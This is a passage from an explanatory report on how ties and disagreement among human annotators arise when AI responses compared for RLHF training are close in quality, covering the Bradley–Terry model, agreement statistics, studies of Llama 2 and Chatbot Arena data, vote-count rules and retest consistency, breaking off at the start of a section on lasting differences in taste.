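# Ties and annotator disagreement when the compared AI responses are close in quality

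## How preference comparisons work and why close pairs are hard

Preference comparison is a way of training AI language models on human judgments. An annotator reads two responses to the same prompt, called a preference pair, and records which is better. Nobody can write a formula for "a helpful answer", but most people can easily tell which of two answers is better, so developers collect hundreds of thousands of these judgments and train models on them. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

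The procedure works best when one response is plainly better. When the two are close, annotators may call the pair a tie or disagree about which is better. Either way, the developer has paid for a judgment but learned little about which response to encourage.

### The training loop

Companies publish little about how they collect preferences. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, knew of no open model in 2026 whose developers had released both their human preference data and their methods of collecting it. One of the fuller public accounts is still Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which describes each step.

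An annotator wrote a prompt, and two variants of the current chat model, run at different randomness settings, each produced a response. The annotator then had to pick the better one and could not decline, which is called a forced choice. The annotator also rated the strength of the preference on four grades, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better / unsure".

Meta used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives any single response a score that predicts human choices. It began as a copy of the chat model. The engineers removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. The reward model could then stand in for the annotators. The chat model produced many responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and Meta trained the chat model further on the top scorer. Later versions added a reinforcement learning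 algorithm that pushes the chat model towards higher scores directly. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the pairs themselves.)

Meta then repeated the process. The chat model's writing changed as it improved, and a reward model is less accurate on text unlike the text it was trained on, so Meta collected new pairs from the latest chat model before each round of tuning. It collected comparisons in weekly batches, reaching about 1.4 million, and trained five successive RLHF versions of the chat model. Lambert describes collecting this kind of "on-policy" data as current practice.

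In a late round, annotators compare two responses from the latest model, or one from it and one from its immediate predecessor. Both sides of the pair have improved since the first round, so the clumsy responses of that round no longer appear.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which the mathematician Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952, as Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) recount in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*. It also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Each response has a positive strength s, and the chance that A wins is A's share of the total:

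P(A preferred) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Write each strength as s = e^r, where r is the score, and divide top and bottom by s_A. Only the difference between the scores is left:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)) = σ(Δ), with Δ = r_A − r_B

Here Δ is the quality gap and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half at Δ = 0. A near-tie is a pair whose gap is so small that annotators choose each response about equally often.

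Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, the loss is

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 2.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this logistic regression on reward differences.

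*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's simplifying assumptions: preferences are never circular, a single number captures quality, only the difference between scores matters, and the annotator's identity doesn't matter. Real annotators often break these assumptions. The basic model also leaves out ties, though later versions add them as a third outcome.

### How often two annotators agree

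Suppose two annotators judge the same pair independently, and each prefers A with probability p. Both choose A with probability p × p, and both choose B with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p). Their chance of agreeing is the sum:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Putting p = σ(Δ) into this formula gives these figures. The last column is the better response's average winning margin per 100 votes.

| Quality gap Δ | Chance that an annotator picks the better response | Chance that two annotators agree | Margin per 100 votes |
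|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 76 |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 46 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 24 |
| 0.1 | 52% | 50% | 5 |

As the quality gap between two responses narrows, agreement between annotators falls close to chance while a clear preference for the better response remains. At a gap of 0.5, the better response wins by 62 votes to 38, but two annotators agree only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) uses the quantity μ = 2p − 1, which is the margin in the table as a fraction. Agreement equals (1 + μ²)/2. Squaring a small fraction makes it much smaller, so a small margin raises agreement only slightly above chance.

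The margin between the votes for each response also determines how much training can learn from a pair. While the reward model still scores the two responses equally, each vote pushes their scores apart with the same force, so opposing votes cancel. With a hundred votes, the expected margin for the better response is 76 votes at Δ = 2 but only 5 at Δ = 0.1, where chance typically shifts it by about 10 in either direction. At that gap, even a hundred annotators would produce a majority for the worse response about 27% of the time, and few developers buy more than a handful of votes per pair. The same randomness limits how accurately any reward model can predict individual choices.

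Using the table to infer the gap from agreement requires care for two reasons. First, agreement across a data set is an average over its pairs. If half the pairs have a gap of 2 and half a gap of 0.1, overall agreement is about 65%, close to what a data set containing only pairs with moderate gaps would give. Second, an even split on one pair has more than one possible cause. Every annotator may be wavering, half may firmly prefer A and the other half B, or all may see a tie and guess because they have to choose. Saravanan and colleagues prove that single forced choices from anonymous annotators cannot distinguish these cases, because in all three the votes split evenly and two different annotators agree half the time.

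### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement of 50% sounds like something, but two people who never read the responses would reach it on a two-way choice. Statisticians therefore subtract the agreement that luck would produce and rescale:

corrected agreement = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Perfect agreement scores 1 and pure luck scores 0. The three most common statistics in this field share this form but estimate chance differently. Cohen's kappa multiplies the two annotators' own rates of using each answer. Krippendorff's alpha pools everyone's answers and handles any number of annotators and missing labels, which is useful when nobody labels every pair. Gwet's AC1 assumes that lucky agreement arises only when at least one annotator is answering at random, and that a lopsided set of answers is a sign that few annotators are doing so, as Honda and Ohyama (2020) explain in *Homogeneity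 score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives AC1's chance term as the sum of π_k(1 − π_k) over all possible answers, divided by K − 1, where K is the number of possible answers and π_k is the share of all answers that fall on answer k.

For forced choices, which statistic is used hardly matters. If software shuffles which response appears on the left, "left" and "right" each get about half the answers, so chance agreement is about one half under all three statistics. Corrected agreement is then about twice the raw agreement minus one, so the table's 61% becomes 0.21 and its 53% becomes 0.06.

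A tie option changes that. Suppose two annotators judge 100 close pairs and may answer "A", "B" or "tie". Both say "tie" on 76 pairs, both say "A" on 2 and both say "B" on 2. On the remaining 20, one says "tie" and the other picks a winner, with each annotator picking A on 5 pairs and B on 5. Each annotator therefore answers "tie" 86 times, "A" 7 times and "B" 7 times.

| Statistic | Agreement put down to chance | Result |
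|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | none | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 74.9% | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 74.8% | 0.21 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 12.5% | 0.77 |

The same hundred pairs look poor by kappa and good by AC1. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, describe this effect as the kappa paradox: when one answer dominates, kappa can be low although raw agreement is high. They warn against comparing kappa with AC1, or applying kappa's verbal scale ("fair", "moderate", "substantial") to AC1. The low kappa is still informative here. At least one annotator named a better response on 24 of the pairs, and the other annotator chose the same response on only 4 of those. The two annotators' judgments are therefore of little use for deciding which response is better, and kappa reflects this better than AC1 does. Comparisons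 of kappa over time can mislead, because if ties become more common, kappa can fall while raw agreement stays the same.

Touvron and colleagues measured annotator agreement with AC2, a version of Gwet's statistic that gives partial credit for grades that are close on an ordered scale. With three annotators per comparison and seven possible grades, AC2 ranged from 0.37 to 0.55. It was lower when the models had similar win rates, as with the largest Llama 2 chat model and ChatGPT, and higher when one model clearly won, as the formula predicts. But win rates summarize results over thousands of prompts, so similar win rates don't show that the two responses an annotator compared on a given prompt were close in quality.

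### Equal models and equal responses

The largest Llama 2 chat model won 36% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. Although the two models were nearly even on average, annotators picked a winner in more than two thirds of the comparisons.

Suppose one model leads by 2 on every coding prompt and trails by 2 on every poetry prompt, and that half the prompts are of each kind. The models' average gap is zero and each wins half the time, but two annotators would still agree 79% of the time on any given pair.

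Data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models, suggest that the gap between two models' ratings is a weak guide to whether a comparison ends in a draw. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sorted 106,000 of the site's comparisons by that gap. Draws were about as common between closely rated models as between distant ones, and became slightly rarer only in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. The prompt made more difference. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons whose prompts a language model graded for difficulty and subjectivity, the easiest prompts were 1.37 times as likely as the rest to end in a draw, and the most objective ones 1.35 times. On an easy, objective prompt, such as one asking for the capital of France, a weak model and a strong one can both answer correctly. Convergence among the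 leading models on a leaderboard therefore does not show that annotators are seeing pairs of responses closer in quality.

In training, both responses in a pair often come from the same model, so the gap in quality between them depends on how much the model's responses to that prompt vary. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) assumes that the quality of sampled responses follows a bell curve and that annotators are more likely to order a pair correctly when the gap is larger. On a bell curve, the average gap between two responses is about 1.13 standard deviations. A single model can therefore produce clear pairs for prompts where its responses vary widely in quality, but it produces near-ties for prompts where it gives much the same response each time.

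### Near-copies and balanced merits

Two responses can be equal in quality because they are almost the same text, or because they differ greatly but have strengths that balance out. Lambert illustrates how noisy preference data can be with a pair of very similar responses that ChatGPT once showed him from two test versions. In the second case, one response might be short and clear, while the other is long and covers an exception that the first leaves out.

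The Bradley–Terry model assigns Δ = 0 both to near-copies and to responses whose different merits balance out. An older model, which the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927 and Ameli and colleagues adapt to chatbots, distinguishes the two cases. Each score has a fixed average and a random part that changes from one judgment to the next, and the choice depends on the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of the difference between the scores. Near-copies share most of their features, so an annotator who dislikes bullet points marks both down. Their random parts rise and fall together, and the difference between the scores hardly varies. When different merits balance out, the random parts move separately, and the difference varies widely from one annotator to the next.

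When the average gap is even slightly above zero, the spread affects how many annotators choose the better response. If the gap and the spread are both 0.1, the ratio of gap to spread is 1 and 73% of annotators choose the better response. If the gap is 0.1 and the spread is 1, the ratio is 0.1 and 52% do. Two copies of the same answer, one with a wrong date, are an example of the first case. They are close in overall quality but easy to judge, provided the annotator notices the date.

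### A small gap and a high level

Near-ties can occur between bad responses as well as good ones, because the formula depends only on Δ, the difference between the two scores. Adding the same amount to both scores leaves Δ unchanged, so the formula predicts the same votes for responses scored 5.0 and 4.9 as for responses scored −5.0 and −5.1. In Meta's safety data, both responses were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. Annotators chose a winner in the unsafe pairs too, but the label records only that they preferred one unsafe response to the other.

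Chatbot Arena's voting screen has separate buttons for "tie" and "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) model a visitor as rejecting both responses if even the better one falls short of the visitor's own standard. Otherwise, the difference between the responses decides the winner. In nearly 1.3 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that had not changed, "both are bad" averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties did not change. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend either. Visitors had become harder to satisfy but no worse at telling the two responses apart, a change that a forced choice between A and B would have hidden.

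## Whether ties and disagreement rise as responses improve

Llama 2 is the best-documented case of close calls becoming more common during training. Touvron and colleagues found that, over all 14 weekly batches of comparisons, the share of pairs marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply while the share marked "significantly better" fell. They attributed the change to better chat models writing the responses as training went on, so that annotators more often had to choose between two equally good answers.

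Sampling noise cannot explain the trend. Even the first and smallest batch had 5,561 comparisons, enough to measure a share to within about 1.3 percentage points if the judgments were independent. But other things besides the chat model changed over those 14 weeks.

### What else changed in Llama 2's batches

| | Batch 1 | Batch 7 | Batch 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,561 | 84,388 | 249,356 |
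| Average length of a response, in tokens (word fragments) | 159 | 210 | 259 |
| Average length of a full example, in tokens | 547 | 662 | 1,008 |

Meta asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones. When the researchers scored sampled responses with a reward model, both the median and the best score fell over the batches, which they attributed to harder prompts. By that measure, the growth in close calls can't simply mean that both responses were approaching perfection.

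Any of these changes could have altered the labels. Longer responses take more effort to compare, which may lead a tired annotator to choose "unsure". Meta also kept adding annotators, who may have used the four grades differently from the first group. Harder prompts could have made close calls either rarer or more common. On Chatbot Arena the easiest prompts produced the most draws, which suggests that harder prompts should have made close calls rarer and that the model's improvement outweighed this effect. But both responses to a hard prompt can fail, or the annotator may be unable to check them. These causes can't be separated using the weekly batches, because they all changed at the same time.

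The labels don't measure disagreement either, because one annotator's "unsure" doesn't show whether a second annotator would also be unsure. The AC2 scores of 0.37 to 0.55 come from a separate evaluation against other companies' models, so they cannot show whether agreement fell from batch to batch. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators agreed more often, and their reward model was more accurate, when the responses were clearly different than when they were similar. Since similar pairs made up a growing share of the data, average agreement probably fell, but that is an inference from two separate results.

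### Agreement at a known quality gap

In ordinary preference data, the true quality gap is unknown, so researchers have to infer it from the same votes they want to explain. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *JUDGMENTBENCH* by creating the gap themselves. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate answers to 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a reply brief. For each answer, the instructions set six qualities, including precision, completeness and judgment, to the same level. Fifty-one lawyers took part in the study, which collected 1,530 forced choices between answers of different levels.

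The lawyers preferred the higher-level answer 66.9% of the time. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favored the same level 55.3% of the time. The agreement formula from the previous section gives 55.7% when p is 0.669, so a modest preference that all the lawyers share would explain agreement this low. (The lawyers usually saw different versions of each answer, so the figure measures agreement about levels, not about identical texts.)

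A wider gap in quality seemed to make the choice easier. In a subset of 300 judgments, lawyers chose excellent over intermediate answers 74.4% of the time and excellent over good ones 64.2% of the time. Under the formula, those rates give expected agreement of 62% and 54%. The difference between the two rates is only suggestive. Even if all 300 judgments were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time, and the judgments came from only 12 lawyers.

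Length is a more serious complication. The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. For the same 300 judgments, Yang and colleagues kept the excellent answer, regenerated the weaker one to make it the longer of the two, and asked the same lawyers to choose again. The excellent answer's win rate dropped to 42.8% against intermediate answers and 45.0% against good ones. If length helps the longer answer as much as it hurts the shorter one, about two thirds of the original advantage was associated with length. This need not be bias, since a longer legal memo may really be more thorough. Still, the lawyers may have been responding to a gap in length, so the experiment is weaker evidence for a link between quality gap and agreement than its design would suggest.

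### Agreement on recent models' responses

The strongest recent example of disagreement comes from fiction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) paired GPT-5's stories with GPT-4o's, and DeepSeek-R1's with DeepSeek-V3's. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs and had to choose a winner in each. Two readers agreed on which story they preferred overall 51.9% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.04.

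The researchers compared this with the 2024 study that introduced their rating scale. That study included stories by much weaker models, and its stories varied more in quality. Averages over five readers had a reliability of 0.60 in that study and about 0.27 in the new data, on a scale where 1 means that the averages separate the stories perfectly. The drop is consistent with disagreement rising as models improve, but the older study asked for ratings and the newer one for choices, and the readers and story prompts also differed.

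A 60% preference for one story in every pair would also produce 52% agreement, almost exactly the observed figure. The researchers take the fact that all seven readers chose the same story in three clear cases as evidence that the readers could recognize a real difference. This evidence is weak because seven coin tosses all match about once in 64 tries, so random voting on one question would be expected to give about one unanimous result in 60 pairs.

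Other recent data show much higher agreement. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of report pairs. Corrected agreement was 0.50 for law and regulation, where experts can check many claims, and 0.35 for the arts. So disagreement is not inevitable with recent models, and some of the variation comes from the subject of the prompt.

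When annotators may call a tie, much of their disagreement is about whether to do so. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68. The researchers had dropped a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest, which raises these figures a little. A forced choice would have turned many of these tie votes into apparent disagreement about which answer was better.

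None of these data sets measures how the share of ties changes as a model improves. A direct test would have the same annotators compare responses to the same prompts for each successive model and report the share of ties. No developer appears to have published such results for models from 2026 or earlier.

### Even models, uneven responses

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) appears to strongly support the idea that the top models have become equal. In the study, 47 people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to an expert's reference answer. The researchers then converted the ratings into a deviation from the reference, where 0% is a perfect match.

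Eight of the models scored between 77.6% and 80.5%. The researchers ran equivalence tests to show that these eight were equal and not merely hard to tell apart. An ordinary test checks for a difference larger than zero, which a small study can easily miss. An equivalence test starts by assuming that the difference exceeds a chosen limit, and two models count as equivalent only if the data rule that out in both directions. All 28 pairs passed with a limit of 5 percentage points, and 24 passed with a limit of 3.

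However, these were the eight lowest-rated models, and their answers averaged below 2 out of 5. Claude and Gemini were far from them, with deviations of 47.0% and 49.4%. Equality here means being equally far from a reference answer. It doesn't imply high quality, and it isn't a tie in a direct comparison, because nobody compared two answers side by side.

The two leading models, Gemini and Claude, differ by only 2.4 points in overall score, yet their results on individual questions are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. Gemini deviated far less in reasoning (26.3% against 40.1%) and Claude far less in specialist knowledge (45.9% against 82.7%). Calculated from the spreads that Aledhari and colleagues report, the typical difference between the two on a single question is about 30 points. An annotator comparing their answers would therefore often see one as clearly better, despite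 the similar overall scores.

### Why two studies of draws disagree

The same distinction helps explain a conflict between two analyses of votes on chatbots. Tang and colleagues argue that draws are weak evidence that two models are equally able. Draws made up roughly 30–40% of the votes in each of their three data sets, which cover text chat, web search and questions about images. In the text data, draws were hardly more likely when the models' ratings were close, but they were more likely when prompts were very easy or highly objective (see the previous section).

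Tang and colleagues also used rating systems to test whether draws signal equal ability. Elo and similar systems move two models' ratings closer together after a draw, as they do for chess players. If draws signaled equal ability, ignoring them should make the ratings worse. Tang and colleagues reran four rating systems without updating on draws and then predicted each next vote, including draws. Accuracy improved by 0.5–3% in relative terms, depending on the system. Discarding the same number of votes at random made almost no difference.

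Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, reports an apparently opposite result. Lee defines the preference margin for a pair of models as the win rate among decisive votes minus one half. Among Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%. It was 21.1% among pairs with margins of 0.10 or less, where neither model won more than 60% of the decisive votes. The correlation between margin and tie share was −0.575.

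Both results can hold at once if the quality gap varies a lot from prompt to prompt. As an illustration, suppose the gaps between two models' responses follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, centered on the average gap between the models. Suppose also that annotators call a tie whenever two responses are within 0.5 of each other.

| Average gap between the models | Stronger model's win rate under forced choice | Share of ties when allowed |
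|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 59% | 25% |
| 1 | 67% | 21% |
| 2 | 81% | 11% |

The share of ties is almost the same when one model wins 59% of the time as when the two models are evenly matched. It falls by more than half only when one model wins about 80% of the time. At smaller gaps, the variation between prompts is much larger than the difference between the models.

The two studies appear to cover different parts of this table. When Tang and colleagues left out draws, the ratings predicted the winner of a text-chat vote only about 61% of the time, which suggests most votes were between models with modest gaps. In Lee's median pair, by contrast, the stronger model won 82% of the decisive votes. Lee attributes these wide margins to selection, because pairs with a clear winner tended to attract more votes. The rise in ties as the gap nears zero is visible in Lee's sample because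 it includes so many lopsided pairs.

The studies also seem to have counted draws differently. Lee's median of 11.4% is far below Tang and colleagues' 30–40%. Tang and colleagues recognize only wins, losses and draws, so they presumably counted votes for "both are bad" as draws. Those votes averaged 17.1% in the data that Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyzed, enough to account for much of the difference. Such votes reflect how good the responses are rather than how close they are in quality, so counting them as draws would weaken any link between draws and the closeness of two models.

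Improving a model should therefore produce more ties when it brings the responses to each prompt closer together. This can happen when prompts that used to separate good answers from bad ones become easy, so that both responses get them right. Tang and colleagues' risk ratio of 1.37 implies that if 35% of votes on other prompts are draws, about 48% of votes on very easy prompts would be. Harder prompts can offset the effect, and a model that improves while its answers remain varied may produce no more ties than before.

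### Equal quality or too few votes

An inconclusive result can mean that two models are equal or that too few people voted. Lee gives a rule for the number of decisive votes needed to detect a preference:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The rule comes from a standard calculation that sets the true margin δ equal to 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solves for n. Here 0.5/√n is the standard error, the typical amount by which chance moves an even win rate with n votes. A result must be 1.96 standard errors from one half to pass the usual 5% significance test. For the test to succeed nine times in ten, the true margin must be 1.28 standard errors larger than that, or 3.24 in total.

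A model that wins 56% of decisive votes has a margin of 0.06, so confirming its lead takes about 731 decisive votes. Halving the margin quadruples the number of decisive votes needed. If 21% of all votes are ties, the developer has to collect about 925 votes to get 731 decisive ones.

Lee suggests first estimating the margin with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes. A pilot is good for spotting large differences, but its imprecision makes it poor for planning around small ones. If a model wins 28 of 50 votes, its measured win rate is 56%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. The rule would require only 66 votes if the true rate were 70%, and no number would be enough if it were 50%.

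Showing that two models are equal takes about as many votes as showing that they differ. An equivalence test like the one Aledhari and colleagues ran can show that the true win rate lies within δ of one half. If the models are exactly even, a 90% chance of showing this requires about 2.71/δ² decisive votes, which is 752 votes for a margin of 6 percentage points and about 3,000 for a margin of 3.

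Touvron and colleagues compared Llama 2 with ChatGPT on 4,173 prompts, and 31.5% of the comparisons ended in ties. If each prompt counts as one vote, about 2,860 decisive votes remain. The largest Llama 2 model won 52.6% of them, with a 95% interval of roughly 50.7% to 54.4%. Its lead is therefore statistically detectable, but the whole interval is within 5 points of an even split. Reporting only that the models "did not differ" or that one "won" would leave out part of this result.

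Close contests between models are common by Lee's count, but far from universal. The win rate was within 10 percentage points of 50% for 6 of 34 Chatbot Arena pairs (17.6%) and 3 of 15 pairs on MT-Bench, a fixed set of test prompts (20%). The share was 41% among 66 pairs of coding models, even though voters could run the code. It was 14.2% for image generators, where each comparison was between two models on a single prompt. The shares for code and images are rough because they include comparisons with as few as 10 decisive votes. With 10 votes, a contest that one model truly wins 70% of the time will look close about a third of the time.

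The number of votes is a much bigger obstacle for individual pairs of responses, which usually get only a handful. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports an unusually large number, 25 judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. On some pairs, the annotators divided almost evenly among all the possible answers. Yet by Lee's rule, 25 decisive votes reliably reveal a preference only if about 82% or more of annotators share it. A split of 13 to 12 is compatible with a true win rate from about 32% to 72%.

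Measuring whether disagreement is rising requires far less annotation, because a developer can pool many pairs. If two annotators independently judge each of 1,000 randomly chosen pairs from a batch, their measured rate of agreement is accurate to within about 3 percentage points. That is accurate enough to clearly detect a fall from 62% to 54% between two batches, the rates implied by Yang and colleagues' data for wide and narrow gaps. The developer would still not know which of the 1,000 pairs were near-ties.

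## Finding out why annotators disagree on close pairs

When agreement falls or ties become more common, the developer needs to know why, because the remedy depends on the cause. There are at least four possible causes. An annotator's judgment may be unstable, so they would answer differently on another day. Annotators may have lasting differences in taste or values. They may see the same small difference but have different thresholds for calling it a tie. Or their standards may shift over time, so that a pair gets a different label in June than in January.

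Collecting more votes averages out unstable judgments but can't resolve differences in taste. Defining "tie" more clearly helps only if annotators have different thresholds for calling a tie. Each of these causes of disagreement needs a different test.

| Cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable judgments | Show the same annotator the same pair again | Annotators contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other |
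| Lasting differences in taste or values | Give each pair to several annotators and repeat some pairs | Annotators repeat their own answers but contradict each other |
| Different tie thresholds | Compare tie rates by person on randomly assigned pairs | Some people call many more ties, but annotators rarely name opposite winners |
| Shifting standards | Have annotators re-label a frozen set of pairs each month | The labels change although the pairs do not |

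### Comparing retest consistency with agreement

Retest consistency is how often one annotator gives the same answer when the same pair comes up again. Suppose annotator i chooses response A with probability p_i each time, independently of earlier answers. That annotator's two answers match with probability p_i² + (1 − p_i)², and the average over all annotators is the retest consistency. Two different annotators match with probability p̄² + (1 − p̄)², where p̄ is the average of the p_i. Subtracting one from the other leaves

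retest consistency − agreement = 2 × (variance of p_i across annotators)

If all annotators share one choice probability, the variance is zero and retest consistency equals agreement. The more their probabilities differ, the further retest consistency rises above agreement. This also holds for averages over many pairs, if both figures come from the same pairs and annotators.

| | Everyone wavers | Two firm camps |
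|---|---|---|
| Chance that an annotator chooses A | 72% for everyone | 95% for three quarters of annotators, 5% for the rest |
| Share of votes for A | 72% | 72% |
| Agreement between annotators | 60% | 60% |
| Retest consistency | 60% | 90% |

If annotators repeat their own earlier choices 90% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time, this suggests lasting differences between them, while 60% on both measures suggests noise. Without the retest, the votes look the same in both cases. More votes will confirm that annotators lean towards response A if everyone wavers, but if there are two camps, they will only measure the size of the camps more precisely, and a quarter of the annotators will still prefer response B.

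In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) proposed comparing retest consistency with agreement between annotators for language data in general. They expected subjective items to have high consistency but low agreement, and ambiguous items to score low on both. To test this, two researchers labelled items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The two often disagreed with each other, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their labels did not explain the consistency and agreement scores. The comparison therefore shows whether annotators repeat their answers but not why, since a confusing prompt and a tired annotator can both lower retest consistency.

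Remembering an earlier answer inflates retest consistency. If annotators recall and repeat a share m of their earlier answers and judge the rest afresh, then

measured consistency = m + (1 − m) × true consistency

If annotators' true consistency is 60%, but they remember and repeat three quarters of their earlier answers, they will appear 90% consistent. Random disagreement would then look like a split between two groups with firm opinions.

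A longer interval between the two judgments reduces this problem. Abercrombie and colleagues searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers and found only 56 relevant ones that measured retest consistency, most of them with both judgments in the same session. Two of the papers tested the effect of the interval, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew. Some of that fall may reflect real changes of mind, so no interval gives a perfect measurement. Shuffling the responses' positions before the repeat also helps, because otherwise an annotator who picks the left response whenever in doubt will look perfectly consistent.

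*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) avoided memory effects by having a different person repeat each judgment. Twenty graduate students compared pairs of answers to a sample of 50 questions, and a second student judged each pair with the answers in reverse order. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% of pairs in the easy set, where quality clearly differed, and 33.2% in the hard set, where it was similar. This supports a link between closeness in quality and disagreement. But since no student judged the same pair twice, the figures combine unstable judgments, differences between students and order effects.

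### How often annotators repeat their own answers

Retest data on preference pairs are scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) reported a small experiment in which people compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT questions. A model wrote one response with access to personal details about the participant and the other without them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of these comparisons again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of them (68.0%).

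Participants repeated their strong preferences more often than their weak ones, with 34 of 46 choices (73.9%) repeated among those first marked "much better" and 17 of 29 (58.6%) among those marked "slightly better". With so few comparisons, a difference this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time even if the two kinds of preference were equally stable. The 95% interval for the overall repeat rate runs from about 57% to 77%, and it would be wider if it accounted for all the judgments coming from just ten people. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their reward model only on "much better" pairs.

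The 68.0% is not directly comparable with a forced-choice figure, because participants could also answer "about the same", and a switch to that answer counted as a change. However, the researchers had selected pairs whose responses differed substantially. Because the questions were personal, nobody else judged the same pairs, so there is no agreement figure to compare with the retest figure. For a sense of scale, an annotator who picks the same response 80% of the time in a forced choice will give the same answer twice 68% of the time.

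Abercrombie and colleagues measured both figures, though on labeling tasks instead of preference pairs. Sixteen crowdworkers labeled 50 items in each of four tasks, such as detecting offensive language, and labeled them again two weeks later. The researchers had chosen items on which earlier annotators disagreed. The crowdworkers contradicted their own earlier label 25.8% of the time and another person's label 33.3% of the time. By the formula above, unstable judgments would account for about three quarters of the disagreement. A few careless people can't explain this, because even the most consistent crowdworker changed 18.5% of their labels.

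Some unstable answers may not reflect a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for inconsistent scores in PRISM, a data set in which people scored chatbot responses. In 136 of 683 cases where one person had scored two very similar exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. The researchers attributed 25 of these 44 to "non-attitudes", meaning answers from people with no real preference to report. For example, one annotator scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, which depend on what the person happens to notice. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion, perhaps because it seemed balanced, and 54 on another,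 perhaps because it seemed evasive.

The 44 cases can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and judged the cause from the content. The annotators also scored responses one at a time instead of comparing them. Someone can score everything more harshly on Tuesday than on Monday and still rank two responses the same way on both days, so these results may overstate how unstable side-by-side choices are.

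Removing inconsistent annotators can change the majority verdict as well as reduce noise. In a second data set, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average, and that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may create part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

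Reading behavior may reveal an annotator's hesitation without a second judgment. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people judged 1,000 preference pairs, with three people per pair. The text was blurred, and participants uncovered it with the mouse as they read. Agreement was lower when participants read for a long time or moved often between the prompt and the responses, and higher when they re-read a response. Participants also tended to skip the later parts of responses, which may contain an error that decides a close pair. A developer could use reading times to choose which pairs to have judged again, but slow reading can also mean that the text is difficult rather than that the annotator is undecided.

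### Lasting differences in taste and values

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known study of what annotators disagree about. It first appeared in 2024 and used data and models from that time or earlier. The researchers examined two data sets with several judgments per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and four annotators compared the responses in each pair directly. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, so the researchers inferred preferences from the score differences.

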